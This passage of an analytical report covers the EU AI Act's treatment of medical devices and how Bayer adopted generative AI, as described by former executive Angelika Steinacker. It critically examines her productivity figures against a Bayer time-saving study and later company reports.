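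Both sides have a financial interest, since BVMed represents companies that would bear the costs and the TÜV companies earn money from testing and certification. Their factual claims can both be true, because a law can require all diagnostic software to be safe and effective without mentioning AI.

The effect of these general demands depends on whether they lead to the right checks in practice. A careful notified body might already ask how well the CTEPH software works for women and older patients and on different scanners, in which case the AI Act would add mostly paperwork. A less careful one might accept a good average result, and the Act's explicit duty to look for bias would then protect patients whom device law had missed. TMF's complaint about inconsistent practice therefore supports both sides, because it shows that companies face unpredictable demands and that general rules alone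 may not secure the same protection everywhere.

#### The unfinished decision on medical devices

The dispute is now about whether device law belongs in Section A or Section B of the Act's Annex I. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and the EU has to write corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

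Negotiators finished the 2026 amendment later than planned because they disagreed about this annex, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They eventually moved only machinery to Section B, leaving medical devices in Section A.

That may not last. In a separate proposal to reform device law, the European Commission (2025) also asked to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I. It published the proposal on 16 December 2025, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Bitkom supports the move as a way to avoid double regulation. The German TÜV association opposes it, and warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the wider reform could remove devices from the AI Act with little notice.

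Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the device reform in December. National governments also have to agree, so as of early December 2026 the high-risk duties for medical AI are still due to begin in August 2028.

Moving devices to Section B need not weaken protection. When lawmakers moved machinery, they ordered the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law by the same date in August 2028. A similar deadline for medical devices would give companies one set of rules and keep most of the safeguards for patients. TÜV AI.Lab's warning about deregulation would be much more convincing if lawmakers set no such deadline.

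#### Whether her view changed

Steinacker's emphasis changed more than her view. Her criticism in 2024 was not new, since she had warned in 2019 that badly designed rules could drive technological progress out of Europe. In the 2024 interview she still called regulation vital, and said that companies had to understand risks such as false output from generative AI and be able to explain how their models work. She was also speaking in different circumstances in 2024, when the interviewer asked her directly whether Europe's early regulation would hold it back. In 2020 no law existed yet, and she was trying to rouse complacent colleagues.

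The two texts are still in some tension. In 2020 she rejected the idea that existing health regulation made AI ethics unnecessary, which is close to what defenders of the Act now say. In 2024 she stressed how much the new rules overlapped with the old ones, which is closer to BVMed's position. The two views are consistent if she wanted AI rules only to fill the gaps in device law, but she never said which duties she would keep. She left Bayer a year before the Commission proposed to move medical devices, and she has made no known public comment on that plan.

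## How Bayer adopted generative AI, by her account

In 2024, her last year at Bayer, Steinacker described the company's generative AI program in a long interview with MM+M, her fullest public account of it. She mostly said "we" and did not say whether she led the program.

### The set-up and the first pilots

Bayer wanted to build secure tools inside its own network and allow outside tools only under its privacy and security rules. It also wanted to use generative AI only where it suited the job, and to train employees to use it in their daily work.

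An employee who pastes source code or patient data into a public chatbot gives it to another company. Steinacker said Bayer had to work with its legal and security staff from the start to prevent such leaks.

A "genAI catalyst team" with members from across the company ran the effort. It set principles, oversaw the tools that Bayer built centrally, and helped the divisions find the uses with the highest return. The divisions otherwise kept their freedom. "It's not a control tower", she said. This split is sensible because every division needs a secure chatbot, but crop scientists and marketers need it for different things. She did not say who decided when the team and a division disagreed, or whether the team could stop a project.

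In one of the small pilots, programmers in the United States tried GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they write. Bayer also began developing an internal version of ChatGPT, and a few hundred employees tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel, before it went on general sale. Steinacker said the coding tool made programmers more productive but only complemented their work.

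Microsoft's *Bayer employees discover productivity and collaboration benefits using generative AI* (2023), a customer story, confirms both Copilot pilots and reports that Bayer had collected more than 700 possible uses. It also explains the Model Store, a Copilot plug-in that Steinacker mentioned only in passing. Bayer's crop scientists had trouble finding each other's predictive models in decades of slides and reports, and the plug-in lets them search in plain language. An American researcher used it to find a model that a colleague in Germany had already built, which saved two to three months of work. Microsoft sells Copilot and presumably picked a flattering example, but the source of the saving is clear.

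### Safeguards and training

Early in the program, Bayer issued guidance on privacy, intellectual property, cybersecurity and compliance, with specific principles for outside tools. Steinacker also mentioned, without giving details, "robust lifecycle management" for internal AI applications, which normally means tracking each one from development to retirement.

Bayer's scientists worried that the tools would produce inaccurate answers or contradict the references. Bayer therefore connected the tools to reputable sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and had people double-check the results.

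In 2019, Steinacker said in Capgemini Research Institute's *Designing ethical and transparent AI for healthcare* that Bayer had no full program on AI ethics but could develop one once the EU assessment list was final. She added that Bayer was testing the list on its cancer software for detecting gene fusions. By 2024, training had grown to include sessions for marketers on writing prompts and following company policy. One of Bayer's larger AI events drew more than 1,000 people. The executive committee had many separate sessions, and Bayer also trained its top 200 leaders.

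She did not mention the expert group's guidelines in the MM+M interview, but most of what she described fits one of their seven requirements.

| Requirement | What Steinacker said in the MM+M interview |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People check the output, and AI complements their work |
| Technical robustness and safety | Bayer checks facts and runs its tools in a secure environment; nothing on fallback plans |
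| Privacy and data governance | Bayer has privacy rules and internal tools, and companies need high-quality data |
| Transparency | Nothing on telling people that they are dealing with AI, or on explaining its output |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Teams should be diverse and data free of bias; nothing on people with disabilities |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability is one reason to choose smaller tools; nothing on jobs |
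| Accountability | Marketers will be more accountable for their content; nothing on audits or redress |

Transparency is the only requirement she did not address at all. It matters because Bayer makes advertising images with AI, and consumers may not know that the images are AI-generated. Bayer may still have had rules on this, since MM+M did not ask about labeling, and she called for explainable models in her PharmaBoardroom interview around the same time.

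Her silence on redress is harder to attribute to the questions she was asked, because in 2019 the Capgemini Research Institute asked her directly who is responsible if an AI system makes a wrong diagnosis. She replied that AI should help doctors make better decisions and that the healthcare system and its regulators would have to define how to use it, but she did not say who should be held responsible for the mistake.

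### Her figures

Steinacker gave MM+M two striking results, without a baseline or a method for either.

The first concerned BioGPT, a generative AI tool for biomedical text that extracts and analyzes data from clinical trials. She said it had made Bayer's medical affairs team almost a hundred times as productive. This is hard to believe of the team's whole job. If the staff spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week extracting data, and the tool does this a hundred times faster, the extraction takes about ten minutes. The other 24 hours of work remain, so the team gets through about 1.7 times as much as before. For the team to become a hundred times as productive, the tool would have to take over at least 99% of its work. The manual checks she described also take time.

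She was more likely describing a single step, such as pulling results out of trial reports. To test even that, Bayer would have to time similar tasks with and without the tool, including the time people spend checking, and compare the errors.

In *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist*, Benaïche, Billaut-Laden and other Bayer employees in France studied whether the company's internal chatbot saved time on letters that ask doctors and patients for more details about a reported side effect. Three workers handled 48 cases without the chatbot and then, in a second period of nine weeks, 74 cases with it. The average time per case fell from about 22 minutes to 17. After adjusting for factors such as the number of questions in a letter, the researchers estimated a saving of 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 32.8%. That would save the team about 11 working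 days a year.

One of the study's three workers was a newcomer, who would probably have become faster in the second period anyway. Recipients answered 42% of the letters written without the tool and 36% of those written with it. That difference could easily be chance, but there were too few letters to rule out a real drop. Benaïche and colleagues did not assess the quality of the drafts, because a person had to review every letter before sending it.

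The workers in the study became about 1.3 times as fast. This is much better evidence than the BioGPT figure, because readers can see how the researchers got their number. But it does not refute that figure, since the tool and the task were both different.

The second result Steinacker reported was "double-digit percent growth" in sales conversion, the share of people who go on to buy. It concerned AI and data analysis in marketing generally, so it is not a result of generative AI. An increase from 2% of visitors buying to 2.2% would count as double-digit growth, because it is a 10% rise. Conversion can also rise without any extra sales if software shows an advertisement mainly to people who would have bought the product anyway.

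Bayer could settle this with an A/B test, showing the AI-supported campaign to one randomly chosen group and the usual campaign to another, then comparing what the groups bought. Steinacker recommended such tests, along with tracking a campaign's cost and production time, but she did not report the result of an A/B test.

### Her views on using AI

As in 2019, Steinacker wanted every project to start from a business need, and she warned against "technology chasing a problem". Her other rule was to pick the simplest tool that works, which she thought mattered for cost and sustainability. A smaller AI model or a fixed rule may be enough. A program that forwards customer emails by country, for example, doesn't need a language model. She wanted marketers to know what their tools cost, because companies pay for prompts as well as licenses.

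She also thought companies should redesign whole processes. For example, she wanted them to consider the creation of marketing material together with its medical, legal and regulatory review. If AI writes drafts faster but the reviewers work at their old pace, the drafts pile up.

In the PharmaBoardroom interview, she called AI a complement to human judgment and said people remained indispensable for "discerning strategic insights and making decisions based on nuanced considerations". Bayer uses the same phrase on its AI web page. The company may have borrowed her words, or she may have been repeating the company's official line. Either way, the interview is weak evidence that the view was distinctly hers.

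Steinacker said that generative AI can hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, so users have to check its output. She called data the "make-or-break" of any AI project, because bias in the data carries over into every tool that depends on it.

For generative AI, checking the output is more practical than relying on the explainable models she also called for, because a scientist can compare a statement with the original paper without knowing why the model produced it. But people tend to check less carefully once a tool is usually right, which is known as automation bias. Steinacker relied heavily on human checks but did not discuss how Bayer would keep them thorough.

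### What became of the tools and rules

The internal chatbot she described is almost certainly myGenAssist, which Benaïche and colleagues say Bayer launched on 21 September 2023. Ridley (2024) interviewed Cristina Nitulescu, the head of digital transformation and IT at Bayer Consumer Health, for *‘The Possibilities Are Limitless’*, an article in the trade publication HBW Insight. Everyone in the division had access to the chatbot by that October, and about 25% were active users. They reported saving two to four hours a week, though such estimates are less reliable than timing the work.

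Bayer now reports more than 40,000 employee users. The notes to *Dr. Bijoy Sagar on Leading Bayer’s Global AI-First Transformation*, a 2025 episode of the CAIO Connect Podcast, describe a platform for more than 50,000 employees. The higher figure may include people who have access but rarely use the platform.

AI coding tools also spread beyond the pilot. About two years after ChatGPT's launch, Bijoy Sagar, Bayer's chief information officer, told the investor Asheem Chandna in *Gen AI Present and Future* that the company had surveyed thousands of its engineers and that all of them found such tools valuable. That finding doesn't measure how much more or better software the engineers produce with the tools.

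In March 2024, Bayer announced a pilot of a generative AI system for agronomists, who advise farmers on crops (Bayer, 2024). E.L.Y., a Bayer tool of this kind, had over 1,500 users in North America when Amanda McClerren, Bayer's crop science technology chief, spoke to AgFunderNews for *Bayer’s 117bn data points and decade-old data culture drive AI advantage*. She said it raised users' productivity by about 60% and saved them about four hours a week. Four hours is a tenth of a normal working week, so the 60% probably refers to searching for information rather than the whole job.

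The largest savings Bayer has reported since then are in documents for regulators. In McKinsey's *Bayer's Sai Jasti on driving productivity in R&D*, Jasti, who leads data science and AI in Bayer's pharmaceutical research, said generative AI had helped produce the documents for a stroke medicine in under four weeks, instead of the usual four or five months. Woods (2026), in *How Bayer Leverages MIT CSAIL to Deliver AI Leadership*, reports a similar gain for a medical imaging document, from four to six weeks to a few days. Neither source explains how Bayer measured the time or whether the times include human review. Woods wrote for an MIT program that Bayer belongs to.

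Bayer has since moved on to AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Jasti described "co-scientists" that search the research literature and make some decisions on their own, but said Bayer was still at an early stage with them. In his account, too, people keep the final say, with laboratory experiments testing the AI's ideas and clinicians judging questions about trials. Sagar's approach resembles the catalyst team's. Mukherjee reports that Sagar said in 2025 that Bayer had built guardrails and encouraged employees to experiment within them, but that he wanted company-wide goals to guide how agents were built.

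Bayer's leaders remain cautious about what AI will do for patients. Its chief executive, Bill Anderson, called the idea that AI will cure human disease a "gross oversimplification" in the December Reuters report *Bayer CEO Anderson says AI will not revolutionise medicine overnight* (2026).

Bayer's written rules on AI have become more detailed. An earlier version of its AI page had only a short statement on bias, privacy, transparency and accountability. The company has since published six principles that draw on the EU's trustworthy AI guidance and the AI Act. The principles are undated, and no known source connects Steinacker with them.

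The principles cover much of what she left out in 2024. Bayer promises to tell people when they are interacting with AI, to label AI-generated content "as required", and to keep its systems traceable and auditable. It accepts that people and the organization are responsible for the results and undertakes to counter automation bias. But it does not say how someone harmed by one of its systems could seek redress. The principles also contain no commitment to publish audit results, so outsiders have little way to check whether Bayer follows them.
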